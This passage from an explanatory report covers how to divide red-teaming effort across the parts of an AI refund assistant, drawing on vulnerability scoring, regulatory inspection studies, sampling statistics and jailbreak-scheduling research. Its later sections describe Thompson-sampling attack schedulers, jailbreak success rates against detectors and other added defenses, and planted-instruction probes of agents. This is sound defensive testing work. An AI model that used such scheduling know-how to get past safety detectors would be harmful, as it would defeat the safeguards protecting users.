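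On April 15, 2026, NIST began giving priority to three classes of flaw, which Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* lists:

- flaws in the KEV catalog
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, such as operating systems, web browsers and identity management

The other flaws stay in the database with the status "Lowest Priority". Users can email NIST to request an analysis, which it will schedule as resources allow. NIST also set aside its backlog of flaws published before March 1, 2026. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organization that submitted the flaw has provided one. CISA made a related cut in September, when it ended its weekly bulletin of new vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*).

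The change makes rankings depend more on scores from outside NIST. These already made up most of the CVSS scores in the fixed-budget study, and when Martinuz and Ceravolo removed them, the CVSS list for 2025 caught one flaw instead of five. EPSS could also suffer, because about 1,300 of the 1,477 inputs in version 3 came from NIST's database, though most of these were labels for individual vendors.

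NIST admits that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. The list of critical software doesn't name AI models or agents, although a flaw in a model or agent that the government uses would still qualify. A flaw in a small supplier's refund tool would probably receive the lowest priority.

### Applying the rankings to AI failures

The four instruments suit the conventional parts of an AI product. For example, the outdated FFmpeg in Microsoft's video case was an ordinary vulnerability that could be addressed by installing a newer version.

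Retraining a model or adding a filter may make a jailbreak work less often without eliminating it. Testers need many attempts to confirm the improvement. Suppose a jailbreak produces a wrong refund in one conversation out of 200. Even if a repair had no effect, testers would have a 37% chance of seeing no wrong refunds in 200 attempts. They would need about 600 attempts to bring that chance down to 5%.

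A low success rate is also weak protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If one attempt in 200 succeeds, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 139 attempts, which a script could make quickly. CVSS can barely represent this, because an analyst can rate an attack's complexity only as low or high. With the other ratings from the double-refund example, the score would be 4.3 for low complexity and 3.1 for high. FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to break a model reliably are more informative.

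CVSS fits harmful answers even less well, because it rates damage only to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A jailbroken model may explain how to make a weapon while the system reveals no private data, alters no records and keeps running normally. The CVSS formula, read literally, scores that jailbreak 0.

Analysts may also disagree about where an AI system ends. CVSS version 3 has a rating called scope, which changes the scoring formula when a flaw affects something beyond the vulnerable part. When a planted ticket makes the refund tool pay out, the score is 4.3 if the analyst treats the assistant and the tool as one system and 5.0 if the analyst treats them as separate. Scope was already one of the definitions that confused the professionals in the survey.

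Some severity schemes address AI directly. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System starts with a CVSS score and adds points for an agent's characteristics, such as its autonomy and access to tools. Microsoft's classification rates prompt injection by what it lets an attacker do, and treats stealing another user's data as more serious than changing a reply. Microsoft's approach is closer to what the shop needs, because the shop can estimate the loss from a consequence but can't convert points for autonomy into dollars or probabilities. Checking either scheme as Martinuz and Ceravolo checked CVSS would require a public record of which AI flaws attackers later used.

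One jailbreak can affect thousands of products that use the same model, with different consequences in each. The model's supplier may know how many products are affected, but only a shop using the model knows how much its refund tool can pay. The shop can also limit its losses before the supplier fixes the jailbreak. Lowering the refund limit from $2,000 to $20 cuts the maximum loss from each payment by 99%, even though the jailbreak still works.

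EPSS would be the hardest of the four to copy for jailbreaks. It needs a shared numbering system and sensors that can recognize each attack, but attackers can keep rewording a jailbreak. A catalog like KEV needs only confirmed cases, so a supplier could start one from its incident reports. SSVC transfers most easily because an analyst can answer its questions about a single finding. For the double refund, the shop would record that strangers can reach the assistant, nobody has yet abused the flaw, a script could repeat the attack, and the attacker would gain only partial control.

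### More findings than anyone can repair

AI tools that search for flaws add to this workload. Katie Noble, a board member of the CVE program, has warned that a surge of AI-assisted reports is straining the program, according to Help Net Security. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier, though NIST's figures don't separate out the flaws that AI found, and submissions were rising before such tools became capable. A team that could judge 100 reports a month but received 133 would have a backlog of about 400 after a year, before counting bogus reports.

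Defenders may also have less time for each repair. CISA issued its June directive partly because attackers could use AI to exploit a flaw sooner after the patch comes out. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) notes that AI can also speed up repairs. It predicts that many flaws in software that AI writes for a single use will never receive a CVE number, so official counts will miss part of the work.

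Faster discovery helps the shop only if its developers can keep up with repairs. Suppose an AI tool doubles the discovery rate for all four components. If developers repaired everything testers found, testing would avert $96,000 in expected losses with the best division of the same 200 hours, up from $72,200. If the extra findings overwhelmed the developers and they repaired only three-quarters of the defects found in each component, testing would avert $72,000, slightly less than without the tool. The shop would then gain more by paying for repairs than by searching for more defects.

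## How regulators choose whom to inspect

The security rankings start from reported flaws, but a regulator usually has to decide where to look before it knows what is wrong. It often has thousands of factories or tax returns to cover and enough inspectors for only a few. Regulators have also chosen some inspections at random, so there is better evidence on whether their targeting works than there is for AI testing.

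### What a clean sample proves

In acceptance sampling, an inspector judges a whole batch by examining part of it. *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines a plan by how many items to sample and how many of them can be defective before the inspector rejects the batch.

Suppose the shop runs a large batch of simulated refund conversations and counts each wrong refund as a defect. Under one plan, testers check 100 conversations and accept the assistant only if none fails. Under another, they check 210 and allow up to two failures. These are the chances that the assistant passes:

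| True failure rate | 100 checked, none may fail | 210 checked, two may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 91% |
| 1% | 37% | 65% |
| 3% | 5% | 5% |

A graph of these chances is called an operating characteristic curve. A US federal regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile includes one for each of its sampling plans to show how well the plan separates good batches from bad ones. Both of the shop's plans stop an assistant that fails 3% of the time. The main effect of tolerating no failures is to reject more good assistants. The plan that does so would turn away an assistant with a 0.5% failure rate 39% of the time, compared with 9% for the plan with the larger sample.

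A sample with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. The jailbreak that worked once in 200 conversations needed about 600 clean attempts to rule out, and the general version of that calculation is called the rule of three. John D. Cook's *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (2010) derives it by looking for the highest failure rate p at which n clean tests in a row would still have a 5% chance:

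(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications, provided there were more than 30 patients. If the shop's testers see 200 conversations without a failure, they can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1.5%. With 10,000 refund requests a month, there could still be up to 150 wrong refunds.

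The 3/n figure is an upper limit, and using it as an estimate can distort a budget. If testers run 30 tests on the filter and 300 on the refund tool without a failure, the limits are 10% and 1%, and the filter looks ten times worse only because it has had fewer tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits may lead to poor decisions later, and advises analysts to include what they already know. If similar assistants had failed once in 1,000 conversations, and the shop added its own 200 failure-free conversations to that record, it would estimate a failure rate of 1 in 1,200.

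The rule also assumes that testers draw conversations at random from those the assistant will face. Attackers choose what to send, so 200 conversations with ordinary customers that show no failures are almost no evidence of how the assistant will handle tickets planted by an attacker.

### Choosing which workplaces to visit

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces but, even together with state agencies, can visit fewer than 1% of them. Each year from 1999 to 2014, under one of its programs, OSHA drew up a list of about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates two years earlier, and a second list of about 7,000 with the next-highest rates. When a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, software picked some at random. The workplaces it picked were otherwise like the ones it passed over, so comparing later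 injuries in the two groups would measure the effect of inspections.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this lottery to measure the effect of inspections. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The paper valued this at about $125,000, roughly 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

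How much inspections reduce injuries is uncertain. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that, in a four-year analysis specified in advance, workplaces chosen by the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries, or 4% fewer among those that inspectors actually visited. If inspections did nothing, a difference this large would still turn up about 7% of the time. The 4% figure is probably too low, because OSHA later visited 24% of the workplaces that the lottery had passed over. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, which used the cutoff for OSHA's list instead of the lottery, estimated a reduction of about 20% for a broader class of injuries.

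Johnson and colleagues then estimated what OSHA could have achieved with the same number of inspections and a different way of choosing. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results:

| Workplaces OSHA would visit | Injuries averted, compared with the actual program |
|---|---|
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 times |
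| Largest predicted benefit from a visit | 2.2 times |

The last two rules can lead a regulator to inspect different factories. Suppose ten injuries are expected at one factory and an inspection would prevent 5% of them, while six are expected at another and an inspection would prevent 20%. A regulator ranking by predicted injuries would inspect the first factory and prevent 0.5 injuries, while one ranking by predicted benefit would inspect the second and prevent 1.2.

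The two rules did almost equally well. One likely reason is that workplaces with more injuries have more to prevent, so both rules pick similar workplaces unless the percentage of injuries that inspections prevent varies a lot. Benefit is also harder to predict. Johnson and colleagues explain in their online appendix that nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection, so they could check predictions of injuries against what happened but not predictions of benefit. In one of their checks, on the lists for 2007 to 2010, targeting by predicted injuries did slightly better, but the margin of error was too wide to tell which rule was better.

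The choice between these rules matters more for the shop. Predicted injuries correspond to a component's risk, and predicted benefit to its marginal return. The shop would test the refund tool first if it ranked components by risk, but the retrieval system first if it ranked them by marginal return.

The simplest rule, counting injuries over four years, achieved three-quarters of the improvement of the best rule. Injuries in a single year vary a lot by chance. A factory that has one bad accident every 20 years can top the list because of it, and an inspector who arrives two years later may find little to correct. An AI developer could likewise gain more from keeping defect records across several releases than from building a prediction model.

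Some of the improvement may come from visiting larger workplaces. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers, while the prediction models ranked them by the number of injuries, which is usually higher at larger workplaces. The comparison fixed the number of inspections but not the inspectors' hours, so the gain per hour is smaller if large sites take longer to inspect. Similarly, flagging large files saves code reviewers little work because large files take longer to review.

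The estimates also cover only workplaces that had already reported high injury rates. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* points out that targeting by injury rate misses firms that underreport their injuries and firms where dangerous conditions haven't yet hurt anyone badly. Similarly, a new refund tool in an AI system has no incidents on record, however broad its permissions are.

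### Inspectors' own judgment

OSHA's lists came from a formula. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied a pollution regulator in India that mostly decided for itself which plants to visit. They worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate for one group of plants, and required it to assign the extra inspections at random. The other plants got only the usual inspections.

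Doubling the inspections only slightly increased compliance. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose, so Duflo and colleagues suspected that the extra inspections did little because they were poorly targeted. They built a model of how the regulator chose which plants to inspect. Half of the plants could expect less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator thought dirtiest might get ten. In simulations with this model, the regulator's own choices cut pollution three times more than the same number of random inspections would have.

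But the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. Experts can therefore be worth following even when they know little, if the worst cases are bad enough and the experts can partly recognize them. This supports letting experienced red-teamers pursue their suspicions instead of covering every component evenly, and giving them better information, such as logs of the refund tool's payments.

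The threefold figure comes from a simulation that compares experts' choices with random selection. The study didn't compare them with a prediction model or a simple rule like OSHA's four-year count. The Indian regulator could also visit a suspect plant up to ten times a year and learn from each visit, whereas a red team testing a new product may have no earlier tests to draw on.

### Inspecting past violators more often

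Regulators can also decide how soon to reinspect a firm based on the result of its last inspection. In 1988 Winston Harrington used this idea to explain a puzzle. As *Regulatory dealing* summarizes it, firms complied much of the time even though the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of complying.

Harrington's model has two groups of firms. Inspectors visit the good group rarely and the bad group often. A firm caught violating in the good group moves to the bad one, and a firm found complying in the bad group has a chance of moving back. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on students with these numbers, in the experiment's own currency:

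| | Good group | Bad group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Cost of complying each period | 200 | 200 |
| Effect of an inspection | Violators move to the bad group | Compliers have a 90% chance of moving back |

In the bad group, the expected fine is 150, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate and save 50. But each round of the experiment had a 90% chance of continuing for another period, so later costs matter too. A firm in the bad group that always violates can expect to pay 1,500 in total, while one that complies until it leaves and then violates in the good group can expect to pay about 877. The chance of leaving the bad group makes compliance worthwhile even though the fine alone doesn't, an effect economists call enforcement leverage.

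In the long run, such a firm would spend about 31% of its time in the bad group, where it would comply, and inspectors would visit it in about 29% of periods. If inspectors visited every firm at that rate and always charged the higher fine, the expected fine would be only 88, and no firm with these costs would comply.

The 114 students responded in the direction that Harrington predicted, but less sharply. With these numbers, students in the bad group should never have violated, but they violated 37% of the time. When Cason and Gangadharan cut the chance of moving back from 90% to 10%, violating became the better choice, but the rate rose only to 49%. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result may not hold if firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their compliance costs.

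Leverage also depends on firms knowing which group they are in. OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on its list until an inspector arrived. An injury rate just above the cutoff raised a workplace's chance of an OSHA visit by about 31 percentage points, but Johnson and colleagues found no fewer injuries afterward at the workplaces above the cutoff that it didn't visit.

The threat of testing can influence the team that maintains a software component, though not the component itself. An AI developer might therefore fully test every change from a team whose last release had a serious defect, and one change in five from the other teams. Teams under full testing need a clear way to earn lighter testing again, especially if the tests sometimes raise false alarms. Cason and Gangadharan note that adding a third group that firms can never leave can greatly reduce violations in theory, but if inspectors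 sometimes mistake compliance for a violation, every firm eventually ends up in that group. Firms in the model break the rules while they are in the lightly inspected group, so a developer shouldn't use light testing for a component that could cause a very large loss.

### Why some inspections should be random

A regulator that inspects only the firms it suspects learns nothing about the rest. If its suspicions are wrong, its records will never show this, because every violation it finds will be at a firm it already suspected. Inspecting some firms at random provides that information and makes inspections harder to predict.

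The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, runs separate programs to catch underpayment and to measure it. Most of its audits target returns that look likely to understate the tax due. Its National Research Program chooses about 15,000 returns a year at random within groups based on income and tax credits, and auditors check these almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate total unpaid tax (one estimate was $441 billion) and to train the model that selects some of the targeted audits. Random audits are unpopular because they burden many honest taxpayers.

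One set of inspections can serve both purposes if the inspectors record each item's chance of selection. Suppose the shop has logs of 1,000 conversations, and a program flags 100 as suspicious. Testers check 50 of the flagged conversations and 45 of the other 900, choosing at random within each group. They find ten wrong refunds among the flagged conversations and one among the others. Each flagged conversation had a 50% chance of selection, so each wrong refund there stands for two. Each of the others had a 5% chance, so the one found there stands for 20:

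estimated wrong refunds = 10/0.5 + 1/0.05 = 40

The program therefore seems to have flagged only half of the wrong refunds. The shop couldn't have estimated this share, called recall, by checking only flagged conversations. But the estimate is rough. If testers had found no wrong refunds in the second group, the estimated total would have been 20, and if they had found two, it would have been 60.

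Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested this approach on IRS research audits from 2006 to 2014. They treated the audited returns as the whole population, so they knew the audit result for each one. Each year a program could select 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and it received the results a year late. It also had to estimate the average understatement across all returns. Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, sorts returns into bins by predicted understatement, selects more often from the high bins, and weights the results as in the shop example.

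| Method | Understated tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

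Bias is how far the estimates were from the truth on average over 20 repetitions, and spread is how much they varied between repetitions. The three targeted methods found similar amounts of tax, and the differences could be due to chance. Choosing only the highest predictions gave a badly biased estimate. Making some selections at random cut the bias by more than half and cost about 5% of the revenue.

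Henderson and colleagues prefer adaptive bin sampling because public agencies often need estimates that are guaranteed to be unbiased, but its estimates varied so much that any one could be far off. Counting both bias and spread, the typical error was about 31% for bin sampling, 19% for selecting only the highest predictions, and 10% for the mixture. An organization with no legal duty to avoid bias might therefore choose the mixture. The mixture uses a model to estimate results for unaudited returns, so it is safer where the model's past predictions still apply.

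Auditors also have to decide what counts as success. Conversable Economist argues that the IRS audits many low-income people because errors in their claims are easy to prove. Ten audits of people with incomes above $10 million might find nothing in nine cases and $500,000 in the tenth. If the shop judged its testers by how often they found a defect, they would start with the instructions, where defects are likely but do little harm.

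### What is different about AI

OSHA's lottery and the IRS's research audits depend on having large numbers of workplaces and tax returns. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so a regulator could examine every company and would mainly have to decide what to test at each. It also couldn't learn much from a lottery among so few. The OSHA study covered about 16,000 listings of workplaces, and the standard error on the effect of being chosen was still about 1.7 percentage points. With 16 developers whose incident counts varied as much as the workplaces' injury counts, the standard error would be more than 50 points, too large to detect a 9% improvement.

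Outcome data are just as scarce. Henderson and colleagues had thousands of audited returns a year, each with 500 pieces of information, and still left out neural networks because they thought they had too little data. The shop has four components and no incident history. Its testers' findings could become training data over several releases, but they would mostly cover the places testers had already chosen to look.

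AI components also change faster than what regulators inspect. OSHA could use injury rates from two years earlier because a factory often keeps the same machines and managers. If developers changed the refund assistant every week and each change had a 2% chance of introducing a serious defect, the chance of at least one serious defect within a year would be 65%. A clean sample applies only to the version tested. A record of past defects may stay useful longer if the developer tracks it by team, since the team may outlast the component.

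Rare, very large losses are the hardest to handle by sampling. By the rule of three, 300 clean conversations show that the failure rate is probably below 1%. If a failure costs $20, the expected loss is at most 20 cents per conversation. If it costs $1 million, the expected loss could still be as high as $10,000 per conversation. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take 3 million clean conversations, so testers need to look for such failures deliberately or limit the damage by restricting what the system can do.

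Random selection transfers best to individual conversations, since even a small shop has thousands of them. Programs can check many with little effort, and people can review a random share of the ones that looked harmless. The shop could also choose components at random for 20 of its 200 expert hours and plan the other 180 around the result. The instructions would then get about five hours instead of none. If the shop's estimates are right, this would raise expected losses by only about $300, and it would have a 22% chance of exposing a defect in the instructions if there is one.

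## Moving effort during a red-teaming campaign, and when to stop

The shop planned its 200 hours before any testing, and early results may give it reasons to change the plan. Suppose testers find a serious defect in the output filter after 10 hours and the developers fix it. If that was the filter's only defect, testers would find nothing in the other 47 hours planned for it. The best use of the remaining 190 hours is then about 148 on the refund tool, 39 on the retrieval system and 3 on the instructions.

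But software defects tend to cluster, so finding one in the filter may be a reason to keep testing there. Statisticians call this a choice between exploitation, which here means attacking where attacks have already worked, and exploration, which means trying parts with few tests. Exploitation alone can use up the budget on the first weak spot testers find, and exploration alone never follows one up. Human teams may need encouragement to explore. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* reports evidence that teams looking for software vulnerabilities are more effective when they search broadly first.

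### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a rule for making this choice after every result. For each component, it draws a random value from the range of success rates that are plausible given the attacks so far, and then attacks the component with the highest draw. If testers start with no information and f of n attacks have succeeded, the plausible rates follow a beta distribution:

plausible success rate ~ Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

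The average of this distribution is (f + 1)/(n + 2), and it narrows as n grows.

Suppose 2 of 10 attacks on the shop's retrieval system have succeeded, and neither of 2 attacks on the refund tool has. The average plausible rate is 25% for both, but the refund tool's rate is much less certain, so its draws vary more. The next attack has a 45% chance of going to the refund tool. A rule that always chose the highest observed rate would compare 20% with 0% and never return to it. Further attacks on the refund tool would change the odds as follows, with the retrieval system still at 2 of 10:

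| Successful attacks on the refund tool | Average plausible rate | Chance that the next attack goes there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 25% | 45% |
| 1 of 3 | 40% | 73% |
| 0 of 10 | 8% | 11% |

This version treats every success as equally valuable. A defect in the refund tool would cost $200,000 and one in the retrieval system $40,000, so the shop should multiply each draw by the corresponding loss before comparing them. After no successes in two attacks, this raises the refund tool's chance of getting the next attack from 45% to 86%. If each attack on the refund tool took five times as long, dividing each draw by the time per attack would bring the chance back to 45%. With both corrections, the method resembles the marginal-return rule, except that it estimates the success rates during the campaign.

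*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tests language models and agents across 12 risk categories, such as prompt injection. After covering each category, it chooses the category for most later tests by Thompson sampling, which uses random draws. Each new test must differ from recent ones in features such as language, role or format, so that one success doesn't lead to hundreds of near copies.

CART found more failures than a fixed set of unmodified prompts in every system where Zhang and colleagues could compare the two. However, CART also rewrote its prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing where to test.

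### Scheduling thirty attacks

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) isolates the choice better because the attacks stay the same. Testers had a library of 30 known attacks and could make up to five attempts to get a model to answer each harmful request, stopping at the first success. The study covered three models and also tested one of them, GPT-5.2, with three added defenses.

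The simplest method tried attacks in order of their success rate on a different set of requests. A second method also asked a language model which attacks suited the request. A third used Thompson sampling to update the success rates with results from earlier requests, and a fourth combined all three sources of information. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one of the five attempts on GPT-5.2 succeeded.

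| Information used | No added defense | Intent reconstruction | Consistency check | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past success | 77.0% | 62.0% | 51.0% | 19.0% |
| Past success and model's judgment | 79.0% | 67.0% | 54.0% | 28.0% |
| Past success and feedback | 77.6% | 62.2% | 54.8% | 25.4% |
| All three | 79.8% | 67.0% | 55.0% | 34.6% |

Past success was nearly as good a guide as all three sources together when there was no added defense. Adding a detector, a separate model that looks for harmful content, made the old ranking misleading. The attack that ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one that ranked seventh became the best.

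Feedback can correct an outdated ranking quickly if past results don't count for too much. The Thompson sampling method gave each attack's past success rate the weight of only five attempts. An attack that had worked 80% of the time would start with an estimated success rate of 71%, and ten straight failures would lower the estimate to 29%.

The study also tested the methods without any past results. On GPT-5.2 without an added defense, trying attacks in random order succeeded for 19% of requests, the language model's judgment alone for 55%, judgment combined with feedback for 61%, and Thompson sampling for 64%. A team testing a new kind of system could therefore recover much of the benefit of past data by learning from its own results as it tests.

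Choosing attacks with a language model can use more tokens than running them. On GPT-5.2 without an added defense, attacks ordered by past success used about 3,500 tokens per request. The combined method used about 2,400 to run attacks but another 11,900 to choose them. Total token use quadrupled, while successes rose by fewer than three per 100 requests.

With the detector, the combined method used slightly fewer tokens per success, 65,000 instead of 70,000. Total use rose from about 13,300 to 22,500 tokens per request, but successes rose from 19 to about 35 per 100 requests. Thompson sampling alone, which doesn't need a language model to choose, used about 45,500 tokens per success. These figures count all tokens equally, although about 90% of the chooser's input came from a cache, which usually makes it cheaper. A team that pays by the token might therefore prefer Thompson sampling alone,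 while one with a strict limit on attempts might prefer the combined method.

### Allocating across components instead of attacks

The study schedules attacks against one system. To schedule hours across components, the shop would need to weight each success by the possible loss and divide by the hours spent, as in the two-component example.

It would also need to decide what counts as a new success. In the study, an attack that works on a second harmful request counts as another success. At the shop, triggering the same double refund from a second customer account usually reveals nothing new, because one repair fixes the problem for both accounts. Testers should therefore count distinct defects. They should also give a component's old results less weight after each repair, because those results describe a version that no longer exists.

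The shop would also have much less feedback. In the study, feedback could come from as many as 500 attempts for each model and defense. If the shop reviewed its plan every ten hours, it would have only 20 results to divide among four components, so its starting estimates would influence the plan for longer. The study's finding that adding a filter can change which attacks work on everything behind it applies directly to the shop, so testers should recheck components they tested before the filter was added.

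### Light probes before heavy ones

Effort can also move in stages. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, describe a framework from the Chinese company Tencent that tests an agent's hosting software, tools, behavior and underlying model in different ways. For behavior, it talks to the agent as a user would and controls the cost in four steps:

1. It works out what the agent can do, such as read documents or run code.
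2. If the agent seems to lack the ability that an attack needs, it sends at most one light probe and moves on.
3. Otherwise it starts with simple requests and moves to more elaborate attacks only when the agent refuses.
4. It stops looking for a type of failure once it has confirmed one case.

Company policies that use the score on a quick test to trigger a more demanding evaluation rely on the same idea. This can save a lot of effort, but only if the first test rarely passes a defective component.

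Suppose a quick check at the shop flags 70% of defective components and 20% of sound ones. If the refund tool passes, its defect probability falls from 30% to 14%, and its risk from $60,000 to about $28,000. That is still more than the $16,000 risk of the retrieval system before any testing. The shop should therefore use the check to adjust a component's share of the hours, but not to decide whether it gets any.

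Light probes also miss failures that appear only occasionally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6% and 64%, so a quick test would have given no reason to test one model more than the other.

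Other gaps come from the type of test. Yang and colleagues argue that repeating a method can't make up for evidence it is unable to produce. For example, a scan for outdated software won't show whether an agent obeys a planted instruction, however often it runs. The first step has a similar weakness when testers learn about an agent only by talking to it. If the shop's assistant doesn't mention that it reads old tickets, the framework may send one probe for planted instructions and move on. The shop can reduce this risk by giving testers a full list of tools and permissions. Stopping after one confirmed case is also risky when cases differ in severity, since a leaked instruction and a leaked password might belong to the same type. The shop can reduce that risk by letting testers continue until they know the worst case.

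### What a clean run justifies

In principle, the shop should stop testing when another hour would cost more than the losses it would avert. In the original plan, that point came after about 217 hours. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* makes the same comparison for fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs. It weighs the cost of machines, staff and repairs against the cost of responding to vulnerabilities that fuzzing would have prevented. The comparison is difficult because it requires estimating what remains undiscovered.

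After 300 random conversations without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, but this bound applies only to customers who resemble the test sample. If one phrasing in 10,000 causes a wrong payment, 300 random conversations would have a 97% chance of missing it, but an attacker who found it could use it repeatedly.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives two reasons why the number of trials can be misleading. First, many tests are variations on a few templates. If the 300 conversations came from 30 templates with ten variations each, and results within a template had a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to only about 158 independent trials, and the bound would rise to roughly 1.9%. Second, an expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each in response to the last, has run one trial, because the messages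 aren't independent.

That one trial can still be strong evidence if the expert is good at finding defects. Kaur suggests measuring this with a positive control, a system known to have the problem. The shop could plant defects in copies of the refund tool and see how often its red team finds them. Suppose the team finds the planted defect 90% of the time and wrongly reports a defect in 10% of sound copies. A campaign that finds nothing would then lower the probability that the real tool has a defect from 30% to about 5%. If the team found only half the planted defects, the probability would fall only to 19%. The planted defects need to be about as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to arrange.

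### Failures seen only once

Testers can use the failures they have found to estimate how many kinds they have yet to find. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* borrows a method from ecologists, who use the number of species they have seen only once to estimate how many they have missed. Few species are probably missing from a sample if most of those in it appear many times, but if many appear only once, others are probably missing.

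The Good–Turing estimate turns this into a formula:

chance that the next test reveals a new kind = kinds seen once ÷ number of tests

Suppose 2,000 automated attacks on the shop's assistant reveal 14 kinds of failure, including six seen once and three seen twice. The chance that the next attack reveals a new kind is about 6/2,000, or 0.3%, so testers can expect to run about 330 more attacks to find one. A related formula estimates the minimum number of kinds still undiscovered by squaring the number seen once and dividing by double the number seen twice, which gives 36/6, or six.

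The method is useful even when testers have found no failures, provided they record other kinds of behavior, such as which steps the software takes. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the same estimate is then an upper limit on the chance that the next test exposes an error, since an error would be a new behavior. If 10,000 attacks caused no wrong payment but produced 20 patterns of tool use seen only once, the limit would be 0.2%. This limit holds only if the checker can recognize a wrong payment.

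Böhme tested these estimates by fuzzing six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The fuzzer chose new inputs based on earlier results, which violates the assumption of random sampling, but the estimates still became more accurate as testing continued. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes to check the reliability of estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer can reach, because teams use them to set budgets and decide when to stop.

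For an AI system, the answer also depends on how testers define a kind of failure. If they count every wording as a separate kind, almost every kind will appear only once and testing will seem barely started. If they group all wrong refunds together, testing may seem finished. Grouping failures by the repair they need would fit the shop's purpose best.

Discovery estimates can also help divide effort. *STADS* describes a Google service that gave more than 50 software projects roughly equal fuzzing time, although some stopped yielding anything new within hours while others kept yielding new results for days. Moving machines from the projects that had stopped to those still yielding results would have been a simple improvement.

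### The rising cost of each discovery

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how discoveries slow down, using almost 300 programs and more than four years of computing time. Twice as many machines found the same vulnerabilities in half the time, but finding each additional vulnerability in a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines. These results come from rescaling the recorded times on the assumption that machines cooperate perfectly, so a real campaign would need more machines.

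This is because testers find the easy vulnerabilities first. If a program has one flaw that appears in 1 of 100 inputs, another in 1 of 1,000, a third in 1 of 10,000, and so on, finding each new flaw takes about ten times as many inputs as finding the last.

This can protect defenders who search first. In one of Böhme and Falk's illustrations, a company uses 100 times its usual number of machines and finds and fixes five new bugs. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase in machines to find about five more. The protection is weaker against an attacker with a different method, who may easily find the remaining bugs. When new discoveries become rare, the shop should consider changing its testers, tools or target component before it concludes that few defects remain.

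### Forecasting rare behavior

Language models give testers something that ordinary software often doesn't: a probability of failure for each request, even when no failure has occurred. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict the worst request in a much larger set. They convert each probability p to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

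They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are, fit a straight line, and extend it. Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a 1.1% chance of causing a failure, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 3.6% chance. The score rises by about 0.3 for this tenfold increase. If it keeps rising at that rate, the most dangerous request in 100,000 will have a 16% chance.

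Jones and colleagues used 900 requests about misuse of dangerous substances to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. They also used forecasts to choose whether a red team should spend its budget on attacks from a cheap model or from a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per attack. Choosing by forecast was right in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often the better choice. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, where a wrong choice would matter most, but the forecasts added little when the options were closer.

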